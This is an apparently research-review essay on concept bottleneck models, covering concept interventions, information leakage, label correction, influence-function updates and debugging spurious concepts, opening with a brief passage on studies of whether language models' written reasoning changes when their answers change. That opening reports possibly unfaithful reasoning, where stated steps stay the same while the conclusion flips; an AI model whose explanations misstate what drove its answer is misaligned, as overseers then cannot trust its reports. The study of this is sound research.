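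*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning before and after its answer changes. Pairs of responses with opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs with the same answer, so the steps often stayed much the same while the conclusion changed. GPT-4o's reasoning, however, did change with its answer. The more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear difference between the two kinds of pairs, and two other models changed too few answers for a reliable comparison. Similar wording doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because two faithful arguments about the same facts can share most of their sentences and differ in the one that determines the answer.

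Most of these models are open or fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems in use at the end of 2026. But they make it unlikely that the problem disappeared with GPT-3.5.

### Whether an edit changes one concept alone

Every test that edits the input assumes that the edit changes only the intended concept. Matton and colleagues say they assume that each concept in a question can change while the others stay fixed, and they acknowledge that the model that writes the edits sometimes makes mistakes. For medical questions, they only removed information, because a changed value is hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear whether the answer should change if a measure of heart function goes from 30 to 35.

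Removing one concept at a time can hide the effects of related concepts, even when every edit is perfect. Suppose a patient's record mentions both fever and shivering, and either would be enough to make a model diagnose an infection. Removing only one of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so neither appears to have an effect, and an explanation that correctly cites the fever would count as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails in some cases of this kind, and suggest editing several concepts together.

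The opposite problem arises when changing one concept should also change others. Among real job applicants, those with a doctorate tend to be older and to have held different jobs. Changing only the degree can produce an improbable person, and a model may respond to that oddity, as an image classifier may respond to a black patch over a bird's tail. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *LIBERTy* by specifying in advance how the concepts in a text depend on one another. When they change one concept, they update those that depend on it before a language model writes the new text. They built three such datasets, for detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence, and found that existing explanation methods had substantial room for improvement on all five models they tested.

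An edit that changes only the degree measures its direct effect, while an edit that also changes the age and jobs that come with it measures its total effect. The direct effect seems the better standard for a grounded explanation, because the explanation should name the features in the text that moved the answer. Matton and colleagues chose it for much the same reason. But a company that wants to know how its screening software treats people with doctorates should prefer the total effect. An explanation that cites the jobs but not the degree could be faithful when judged by the direct effect and misleading when judged by the total effect.

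## Correcting a concept in a single case

When a person finds a wrong concept score, they can replace it. Researchers call this an intervention. The person inspects the concept scores and overwrites a wrong one with the right value, and the label predictor then computes the class again. In the example with two species, the model gave "curved beak" a score of 0.2 and chose species A with a probability of 0.72. Suppose a birder looks at the photograph and sees that the beak is plainly curved. Setting the score to 1.0 gives

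$$A = 1.80 - 1.00 + 1.20 = 2.00 \qquad B = 0.45 + 3.00 + 0.80 = 4.25$$

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{4.25}}{e^{2.00} + e^{4.25}} \approx 0.90$$

so the answer switches to B. The correction affects only this photograph. The concept predictor will make the same mistake on the next similar beak, and a lasting repair requires changing the model.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. In that case, reducing a patient's swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for "swelling" could still improve its estimate of how severe the arthritis is. They also note that probes don't offer the same control. A probe may identify a combination of neurons that predicts "bone spur", but it's unclear how to change the activations so that only the model's representation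 of the bone spur changes.

### The first experiments

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested interventions without human participants, using a program that looked up a concept's true value in the dataset and entered it. On knee x-rays, where the model predicts a grade from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Because the concept labels came mostly from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone. They acknowledge that only a study with radiologists could show this.

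Correcting concepts was less straightforward for the bird photographs. In the sequential and joint models, the label predictor receives scores with no upper or lower limit, so entering a 1 would not necessarily mean "present". For "present", Koh and colleagues entered a score near the top of the range seen in training, and for "absent", one near the bottom. They did not change a concept if the photograph didn't show the relevant part of the bird. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the program picked which concepts to correct in random order.

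They describe the bird results as optimistic, since the simulated person never makes mistakes and all birds of a species share the same labels. The second assumption is especially generous because the class-level labels together identify the species, so the experiment partly measures how well the model uses hints about the answer.

On both datasets, the independently trained model gained the most from corrections. This makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, and corrections supply true values. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the other two models on knee x-rays and less accurate than the joint model on birds, so choosing a model by its accuracy without corrections may mean choosing one that gains less from them.

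### Which concept to check

Few people would check 112 concepts for every photograph. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a method, CooP, that picks the next concept to ask about. It gives each unchecked concept a priority:

$$\text{priority} = \alpha \times \text{uncertainty} + \beta \times \text{influence} - \gamma \times \text{cost}$$

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, which is highest at 0.5. Influence is the difference between the predicted class's current probability and its expected probability after the person answers. Cost is the effort of getting an answer. The method rescales all three to between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on a separate set of images.

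For the photograph with the misjudged beak, the probability of A is 0.721 before any correction. Treating the scores as probabilities gives these values before rescaling:

| Concept | Score | Uncertainty (bits) | P(A) if present | P(A) if absent | Average P(A) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red belly | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.715 | 0.006 |
| curved beak | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.701 | 0.020 |
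| black wing | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.719 | 0.002 |

The beak and the wing are equally uncertain, but the beak has more influence, so the method selects the beak as the concept to ask about. Its influence still seems low for a concept that could move the probability of A to 0.10 or 0.85. It is low because the formula averages the two outcomes before comparing the result with the current value, so a rise and a fall largely cancel. Averaging the sizes of the two changes would give 0.23 for the beak and would probably be a better measure.

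Chauhan and colleagues tested the method on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, again with labels from the datasets in place of a person. On all three, it beat the best fixed order of questions they could find, and that order beat a random one. In the abstract, they report that five questions gave a gain of 5–10% over competitive baselines; in the results, they report a gain of 20–25% over any fixed order. A program that could use the correct answer to choose its questions did noticeably better still, so the method's choice of questions could be improved.

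Users may be unable to answer the method's questions. In one example, the questions were about the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which were folded. These questions are sensible for someone who saw the bird fly, but someone who has only the photograph can't answer them. Answers were available in the experiment only because the labels describe the species. A version for real users would have to account for the chance that the person doesn't know.

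Checking more concepts may also not be worth the effort. In one task from *Measuring What Matters*, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts (one for each row, column and block). It has to be right 99% of the time on the boards it answers, and it defers the rest to a person. On low-resolution images, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) answered 58.8% of the boards by itself. It answered 70.6% when a person checked up to three concepts on each deferred board, and 88.5% when the person checked every concept. But after subtracting the share of concepts the person had to check, the saving in work was 66.6% with either amount of checking.

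### Passing a correction on to related concepts

One answer can sometimes set the values of several concepts. Koh and colleagues grouped the bird attributes so that one answer about wing colour set "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour. This is safe to the extent that the options exclude one another.

Other concepts only tend to occur together. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, a correction from "brown wing" to "black wing" is evidence about the tail, and a model could raise its "black tail" score in response. Leaving the tail score unchanged is also risky. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting one concept without updating related ones can produce a combination unlike any the label predictor has learned from. They cite methods by Vandenhirtz and colleagues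 (2024) and Singhi and colleagues (2024) for updating related concepts after a correction.

The drawback is that a tendency may not hold for the bird in the photograph. If this bird has black wings and a white tail, correcting the wing score makes the tail score worse. It seems best to show the user which other scores have moved so they can reject those changes.

### How much corrections help

Shi and colleagues corrected their multimodal CBM on the full ImageNet and CUB test sets. They raised the score of every concept labelled as present by a fixed amount and left the other scores alone, including any that were wrongly high. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB. On CUB, the edit fixed 60.7% of the wrong answers but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong. Larger increases made more right answers wrong, and the largest increase they tried left both models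 less accurate than they were without the edit.

As a control, they shuffled which concept each label referred to, keeping the number of raised scores the same. Accuracy was then 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB. The gains therefore depended on raising the right scores.

The corrections may also have raised accuracy by revealing information about the true class. In training, the concept labels came from an object detector that looked only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, raising those concepts' scores partly reveals the class. In a separate analysis, Shi and colleagues set every ImageNet concept that was not on the true class's list to zero, and accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%. Knowing which list to use thus raised accuracy almost as much as the correction did. The shuffled control can't rule out this explanation, because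 shuffling would also remove the information about the true class.

Cagliyan and colleagues openly gave a hint of this kind to a classifier that decides from captions. They took test images from the 20 classes it most often got wrong and added a typical phrase for the true class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on flowers, 13.0 on CIFAR-100 and 13.8 on CUB (from 41.7% to 55.5%). Because they added the phrase whether or not the photograph showed the feature it described, the experiment shows that the classifier responds to its captions, but not how much a person would help by correcting captions from what they can see.

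The robot images in *Measuring What Matters* avoid these problems because the researchers defined the rule that assigns robots to two types and know every concept's true value. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the accuracy of a CBM with the right seven concepts, depending on who supplied the corrections and how many they could make per robot.

| Source of the corrections | None (%) | Up to 1 (%) | Up to 3 (%) | All uncertain concepts (%) |
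|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

Setting one concept score per robot to its true value was enough to make the model more accurate than the ordinary network, and correcting more scores added almost nothing. When a simulated expert supplied the values instead, accuracy was highest after one correction and fell with more, presumably because the expert's answers replaced scores that were right more often than the expert was.

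The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections did slight harm. Its mistakes were mostly about whether a robot had knees, which it answered no better than chance. The CBM's own knee detector was also at chance, so this concept needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the benefits swapped too. The person or program making the corrections therefore needs to be good at the concepts that the CBM gets wrong, which average accuracy doesn't reveal.

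Corrections can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. In another version of the task, the list named only the six types of feet seen in training, while 40% of the test robots had other types. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

### When the right value makes the answer worse

Koh and colleagues also found a model that did slightly worse when given true concept values than when using its own predicted ones. They had trained it jointly with very little weight on the concept labels, which encourages leakage.

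The two species without curved beaks, whose "curved beak" scores are 0.10 and 0.20, show how this happens. The model identifies every bird correctly, using only the difference between these scores. Suppose a careful user corrects every score to the true value, 0. This removes the difference, so the label predictor's result, $40 \times \text{score} - 6$, is −6 for every bird. A negative result means "A", so the model labels every bird "A". If the species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every correction was right.

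*Measuring What Matters* found this effect in models with automatically produced concepts. When CLIP supplied the concept labels for training, a label-free CBM classified 71.9% of the robots correctly without corrections, 60.8% after at most one correction per robot and 53.6% after every correction. To find the cause, the researchers rounded the models' scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so most of the damage came from losing the exact scores, not from the new concept values. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

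Shi and colleagues may have had the same problem. When they replaced all their model's scores with zeros and ones from the concept labels, accuracy fell to 49.4% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CUB. They blame missing labels and the loss of information about how strongly each concept was present. Either could explain the drop, since the detector misses concepts that are there. But this replacement is closer to what people usually mean by correcting a model than the edit that raised accuracy is.

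### The case for keeping some leakage

Despite these failures, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that eliminating leakage would be a mistake. Most real lists of concepts are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If a list for classifying animals omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. To be accurate, it needs information from the image that no listed concept contains, which is leakage by definition.

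On this view, leakage does harm when it is in the wrong place. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $t$ be the true values of the listed concepts, $s_i$ the score that a user can overwrite for concept $i$, and $r$ everything else that reaches the label predictor. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". For a model with one score per concept and a separate unnamed part, the conditions are:

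$$\textit{Sufficiency:}\quad I(y;\, r \mid t) \approx I(y;\, x \mid t)$$

$$\textit{Localisation:}\quad I(y;\, s_i \mid r, s_{\text{others}}) \approx I(y;\, t_i \mid t_{\text{others}})$$

Sufficiency means that the unnamed part $r$ contains all the information about the class $y$ that is in the image $x$ but not in the listed concepts. Localisation means that the information "red belly" adds to the other concepts is in the "red belly" score. If $r$ also contained this information, the label predictor could use $r$ instead of the score, and correcting the score might not change the prediction.

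The beak example fails both conditions. The model has no unnamed part to hold the difference between the species, and the "curved beak" score contains 1 bit of information about the species, while the true beak label contains none. Moving that bit to an unnamed unit would satisfy both conditions. A user could then set the beak score to 0 without erasing the information the model needs to distinguish the species.

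To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the predicted class after all the concept scores have been replaced with their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation is harder to train directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it tends to follow anyway, because using a supplied concept value is simpler than ignoring it and storing the same information elsewhere. This is supported by a network trained with the term but no direct penalty for wrong concept scores, which still learned to track the concepts to some degree.

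The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without them. The hybrid's concept scores were about as good as the other model's. Corrections had barely affected earlier hybrids, but this one became more accurate as the program corrected more concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which concepts the two models relied on. On average, they shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species. Two CBMs that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, so the hybrid used the named concepts in much the usual way. A hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.01.

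This is strong evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that such a model explains its predictions well. The hybrid's 26-point lead presumably comes from the unnamed units, so an explanation that lists only the named concepts leaves out what decided many of the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. That seems to confuse explaining a prediction with getting it right. A model without leakage may misidentify a reptile because "scales" is not on its list, but its listed concepts still fully account for its answer.

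Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that the two conditions are enough to make corrections work. The label predictor also has to use the scores properly, and a hybrid's predictor may not do so even when the hybrid meets both conditions.

### The reply: correcting a few concepts is different

Verghese and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a correct intervention can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In an example of their construction, a model has to compute a number for each bird by adding 1 for a crest and 10 for a long tail. Only "crest" is a named concept. An unnamed unit records whether the *predicted* crest and the long tail match, meaning that both are present or both are absent. The label predictor combines this unit with the crest score to work out whether the bird has a long tail.

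For a bird with a crest and a short tail, the right answer is 1. The model misses the crest, and its unnamed unit records a match because no crest and no long tail count as one. The label predictor therefore correctly infers a short tail and answers 0, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the crest to "present", the unnamed unit still records the match based on the missed crest. The label predictor combines that match with the corrected crest, so it wrongly infers a long tail and answers 11, which is off by 10.

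If the model misjudges the crest in 1% of birds, correcting those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Making the mistakes rarer brings the model arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and increasing what the tail is worth beyond 10 makes the harm from correction arbitrarily large.

The theorem settles the mathematical question, but "unlimited harm" overstates what it implies for classifiers. In the construction, the model is wrong about the same birds before and after the correction, and the correction only moves its answers further from the truth. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, accuracy would not change. The more important objection concerns how people use interventions.

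Espinosa Zarlenga's training term measures the error after a user has corrected *every* concept. Someone with 112 concepts to check will correct a few and stop, which leaves the model with a mixture of true values and its own predictions. The training term places no direct constraint on such mixtures. Verghese and colleagues therefore add another term, which penalises any increase in error when a user corrects one more concept:

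$$\text{average of } \max\big(0,\; \text{error after one more correction} - \text{error before it}\big)$$

During training, the program samples sets of already corrected concepts, from none to all but one, and picks the next concept to correct at random. The training penalty can change the unnamed part and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because the model might otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

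The test of the method on CUB used 80 different lists of 50 concepts, with three hybrids trained on each list. Each hybrid went through 512 random orders of correction, from the first concept to the last. Without either added term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, it lowered the error by 0.0019, as intended, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was still worse at some point than with no corrections. With both terms, that share fell to 51.4%, and the largest increase in error fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004.

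The share of harmful orders counts any increase in error, however small, so it can make the harm look worse than it is. If the error is the usual logarithmic loss, an increase of 0.0054 lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value. The figures are also averages over all the test photographs, so even an average near zero can hide individual photographs where a correct value made the prediction much worse. Those cases would matter to a user correcting a single photograph.

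Species accuracy was about 78% with neither added term, with Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, and with both terms. The concept scores were slightly less accurate in the two versions with added terms. Harm tended to be greater when the list of concepts left out more information about the species.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and Espinosa Zarlenga is an author of both. Both accept that incomplete concept lists are normal and that some leakage can be useful. They also agree that a model needs special training before people can rely on correcting it, and that measuring the information in its concept scores can't show whether corrections will help. They still differ on what to train and test for. Verghese and colleagues seem right that it should be a few corrections, since that is what users will make. However, their tests corrected concepts in random orders, while a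 method like that of Chauhan and colleagues would start with the concepts that most influence the answer.

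## Correcting what a concept has come to mean

Overwriting a score corrects the answer for only one photograph. A lasting fix has to change the labels, the concept predictor or the label predictor, depending on what caused the error.

The structure of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) helps diagnose its errors. Knab and colleagues note that when a CBM misclassifies a living room as a bedroom, its concept scores show whether it detected a bed that isn't there or predicted the wrong class from correct scores. But a wrong score can itself have several causes, so distinguishing four faults is useful.

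| Fault | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The training data marks plain wings as striped | Careful annotators agree with each other but not with the training labels | Correct the labels and update the model |
| Poor definition | Nobody decided whether a single pale bar is a stripe | Careful annotators disagree with each other, or agree on labels that an expert rejects | Rewrite the definition and relabel |
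| Stand-in | The "striped wing" score follows stripes on the head | Covering the head changes the score, and covering the wing doesn't | Add examples that separate the two features, or marked regions, and retrain |
| Irrelevant concept | The model detects water correctly and takes it as evidence for a duck | The score is right, but the answer depends on it when it shouldn't | Remove the concept or penalise its use, and retrain |

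It makes sense to check the labels and the definition before looking for a stand-in, because a stand-in can result from bad labels, such as "striped wing" for a bird whose wing is hidden. Whether a concept is irrelevant is a matter of judgement. For example, water is decent evidence for a duck, unless the model also has to identify ducks in a farmyard.

### Rewriting a definition

A definition is clear enough if people who read it label the same photographs in the same way. To measure this, two annotators label a sample independently, once with the old definition and once with the new. Some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

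$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of photographs on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each annotator calls 45 of 100 wings striped, and they agree on 70 photographs. Two people answering at random at these rates would agree on $0.45^2 + 0.55^2$, or 50.5%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.39. Most of the disagreements are over wings with a single pale bar and wings that are half hidden, so under the new definition a striped wing must have at least two parallel bands, and annotators must answer "can't tell" if less than half of the wing is visible. If they now agree on 90 of 100 photographs and call as many wings striped as before, $\kappa$ rises to 0.80.

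The second sample should contain new photographs and preferably go to new annotators, since people who have just argued about the hard cases may agree on them whatever the definition says. Agreement also doesn't show that the definition covers the right cases ("the wing is brown" might get an even higher kappa), so an expert still has to check the borderline examples. After that, every image whose label could change has to be labeled again, including the ones that nobody disputed.

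### Training on labels that remain doubtful

Even with a good definition, some labels will be wrong because annotators get tired and photographs are blurred. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for training language models on human preferences. The adapted version needs no human preferences. The model draws a random value for each concept from its own predicted probabilities, and training favours the dataset's label over the drawn value. If the two are the same, the comparison has no effect.

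Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the label. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the label with a strength of $1-p$. Under the new method, the drawn value differs from the label with probability $1-p$, so the average pull is $(1-p)^2$. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore distort each training step less. However, the proof concerns the absolute size of the distortion, and correct labels also pull less. If the model gives the true value a probability of 0.9, the pull of a correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the pull of a wrong label falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

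The formula implies a more cautious model. If 90% of the labels for some kind of photograph are right, ordinary training settles at a probability of 0.9, while the new method settles at 0.75. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers blocked out a bird with white underparts. The ordinary model gave white underparts a probability of 0.01, while the new one gave 0.53, which is about right when the bird can't be seen.

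In practice, the method works well on birds. Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the CUB labels that annotators were most sure of, and up to 40% of those they were least sure of. A CBM trained in the usual way then identified 73.3% of the birds, while one trained with the new method identified 79.3%. The new method also did better without any added errors, by 80.0% to 75.3%. But because the flips were random, the experiment doesn't show that the method helps when labels are wrong in a consistent way, such as when every sky is labelled "clouds", and I see no reason in the formula to expect it to.

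### Updating a model without training it again

Once the labels are right, the obvious course is to train the model again from scratch. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead estimate what retraining would produce. They use influence functions, a technique that starts from the fact that training stops where the total error is at a minimum. Correcting a label changes the slope of the error at that point. From the change in slope and the curvature $H$, one can estimate how far away the new minimum is:

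$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1} \sum_{\text{corrected labels}} (\text{slope with new label} - \text{slope with old label})$$

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it outputs as the score for each of 100 photographs. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between $\theta$ and the labels. If 30 labels are 1 and the rest are 0, the error is smallest when $\theta$ is the average label, 0.30. Someone then changes five labels from 0 to 1. Each correction changes the slope of the error by −1, and the curvature is 100, so $\theta$ moves by $5/100$ to 0.35, exactly the value that retraining would give.

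The answer is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters change, so the formula gives only an approximation, which gets worse with larger corrections. The full table of curvatures would also be far too large to compute, so Lin and colleagues approximate it.

The update is much faster than retraining. On knee x-rays, retraining took 298 minutes and the update took 2.4, with F1 scores of 0.883 and 0.881. On CUB, retraining took 86 minutes and the update took less than one. Retraining gave an F1 score of 0.797, and the updated model scored 0.796 according to the paper's text but 0.792 according to its table.

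These scores are weaker evidence of the update's quality than they seem. Lin and colleagues flipped one concept label in each of 3% of the images, which amounts to about 0.3% of the knee labels and 0.03% of the bird labels. The model would probably have scored about the same without the update. In a more convincing experiment, they corrupted the species labels of 10% of the bird photographs, then removed the bad data in ten rounds, each time updating the already updated model. Accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6% and ended within 0.2 percentage points of full retraining, so the approximation errors did not accumulate.

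All these errors were random, though, and none of the scores measures whether a concept now matches its name. Influence functions seem well suited to corrected labels that keep arriving in small numbers. Retraining is safer for a model that predicts wing concepts from the head, because correcting it requires a large change, and the influence-function approximation is least reliable for large changes.

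### Why the label predictor has to change too

A label predictor learns to interpret the scores it receives, even when those scores are faulty. Suppose a "striped wing" score actually depends on the head. The score is 0.9 for every photograph of species A and 0.1 for every photograph of species B, so the label predictor is always right if it predicts "A" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. But striped wings are visible in only 60% of the photographs of A, and in 40% of those of B.

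Suppose someone now repairs the concept predictor so that it gives striped wings a score of 0.9 and all others 0.1. The old label predictor still predicts species A when the score is high, and it is right only 60% of the time. Once refitted to the new scores, the label predictor can give the wing less weight and rely more on other concepts, such as crown colour. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues update the concept predictor first and then the label predictor.

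Penaloza and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a CBM on a quarter of CUB and then kept training only the concept predictor, as if new labels were arriving from users' corrections. With one version of their method, labels for all the concepts gave worse results than labels for half of them. They think the concept predictor had drifted from the version the label predictor had been trained with. Penalising changes from the earlier model solved the problem. But the penalty would also hold back real corrections, so when a concept's meaning has to change, refitting the label predictor seems better.

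### Removing a concept that should not count

Deleting an unwanted concept is easy, but its influence can survive. If a model may no longer use "beach", it may use "harbour". Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, developed CBDebug to close off such routes. It works as follows:

1. A person goes through the model's concepts and marks the ones that should not matter for the task. The program removes them.
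2. The program uses the old model's scores for the removed concepts to estimate how strongly each training image shows them.
3. It gives more weight to images that break the unwanted association.
4. It mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images that fit the association, without changing their class.
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

To find the weights, the program copies the data and shuffles the class labels in the copy, which removes any association between class and background. It then trains a small classifier to tell the original data from the shuffled copy. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that an example comes from the copy, its weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations of bird and background would have about 25 examples.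 A waterbird on water gets a weight of $25/45$, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets $25/5$, or 5. With these weights, every combination has the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

Six people used the system on two datasets with misleading associations, including Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water. They tried it with a post-hoc CBM and with PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical image patches. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately.

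| Treatment | Waterbirds, post-hoc CBM (%) | MetaShift, post-hoc CBM (%) | Waterbirds, PIP-Net (%) | MetaShift, PIP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Removal, reweighting and retraining | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

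Removal alone made the post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and relied heavily on the ones people deleted. Ordinary retraining reintroduced background concepts under different names. Before the repair, the most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After ordinary retraining they included "water", and those for landbirds included "bamboo". After CBDebug, the lists contained only bird features, such as "duck-like body" and "orange eyes".

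That is encouraging, but a list of names isn't proof, because an "orange eyes" score could itself respond to water, and Enouen and Galhotra did not test whether it does. The higher accuracy on the worst group is better evidence, although it varied a lot between sessions. For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 16 points, so the small lead of reweighting alone over the full method is weak evidence that it works better. CBDebug also treats an unwanted concept as unwanted for every class, so it can't keep "water" for ducks and drop it for gulls.

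A builder can also try to erase a concept from a frozen network by removing the concept's direction from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added time stamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset and looked for the "time stamp" direction. The usual linear classifier gave large weights to neurons that responded to other things. The pattern-based alternative, a difference of average activations, was closer to the true direction but worse at detecting the stamp. Choosing the method with better detection accuracy would therefore mean erasing the less accurate direction.

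### Training on feedback about explanations

A person can also leave the concept in place and train the model not to use it. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) tests this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial scenes with geometric objects. Scenes in the first of its three classes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. A model that learns "grey" instead of "cube" will therefore do well on the training images and worse on the test images.

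Their model first lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, colour and material, and then classifies the scene from this list. An explanation gives the importance $e_j$ of each attribute for the answer. The user marks the attributes that shouldn't matter, and training then minimises, in simplified form,

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{j\ \text{marked}} e_j^2$$

so the model pays a price for every forbidden reason, even when its answer is right.

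Without feedback, the model classified 98.6% of the validation images correctly, where the cubes were still grey, but only 81.7% of the test images. Feedback based on the true rules for each class raised test accuracy to 91.3%. Stammer and colleagues also gave an ordinary image classifier feedback about regions, by marking the objects that mattered. This raised its accuracy on the same test images only from 70.3% to 70.8%, since marking a cube doesn't show that its shape matters and its colour doesn't. Feedback about regions helped more on a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, where it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

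One general rule can replace thousands of marks. When Stammer and colleagues told the model never to use grey, accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. But average accuracy over the three equally large classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Stammer and colleagues call the overall effect a minor advantage, but the rule made the model worse for anyone who cares about those two classes.

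Stammer and colleagues simulated the users and assumed that the model's attribute detector was nearly perfect. This kind of feedback changes which concepts the model uses to decide. If the "grey" score really measured size, a rule against grey would stop the model from using size.

Later work applied the idea to models whose concepts are image patches. ProtoPDebug (Bontempelli and colleagues, 2023) penalises a model for responding to patches that users have rejected. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiments, it barely changed PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (71.6% with it, 71.9% without).

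### Right answers from swapped concepts

Some models, which researchers call neuro-symbolic, learn their concepts without concept labels. People write down the rule that connects concepts to classes, and training adjusts the concept predictor until the rule gives the right class. A correct rule often doesn't guarantee that the concepts have the right meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training classes as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

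In the example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The table shows a model that has swapped the two concepts.

| In the photograph | Correct scores (pedestrian, red light) | Swapped scores | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | go |
| Pedestrian only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | stop |
| Red light only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | stop |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | stop |

The model with swapped concepts classifies every photograph correctly, and would do the same with more photographs of the same kind. The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. With the swapped concepts, it would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

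The swap is one of many shortcuts. In each of the three situations that require stopping, the rule accepts any of the three pairs of scores that contain at least one 1. There are therefore $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways to assign the scores, of which one is correct.

Labelling the concepts in photographs that show a pedestrian and no red light is enough to rule out the swap. Labels for photographs with both or neither don't help, because swapping the scores doesn't change them there. Labelling the pedestrian-only photographs leaves 9 of the 27 possibilities, and labelling examples of all three stopping situations leaves only the correct one, provided that the model treats similar photographs alike. A second task can also help. If the car must sound its horn whenever there is a pedestrian, 4 possibilities remain, and the swap isn't among them. The "red light" score is still uncertain when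 a pedestrian is present.

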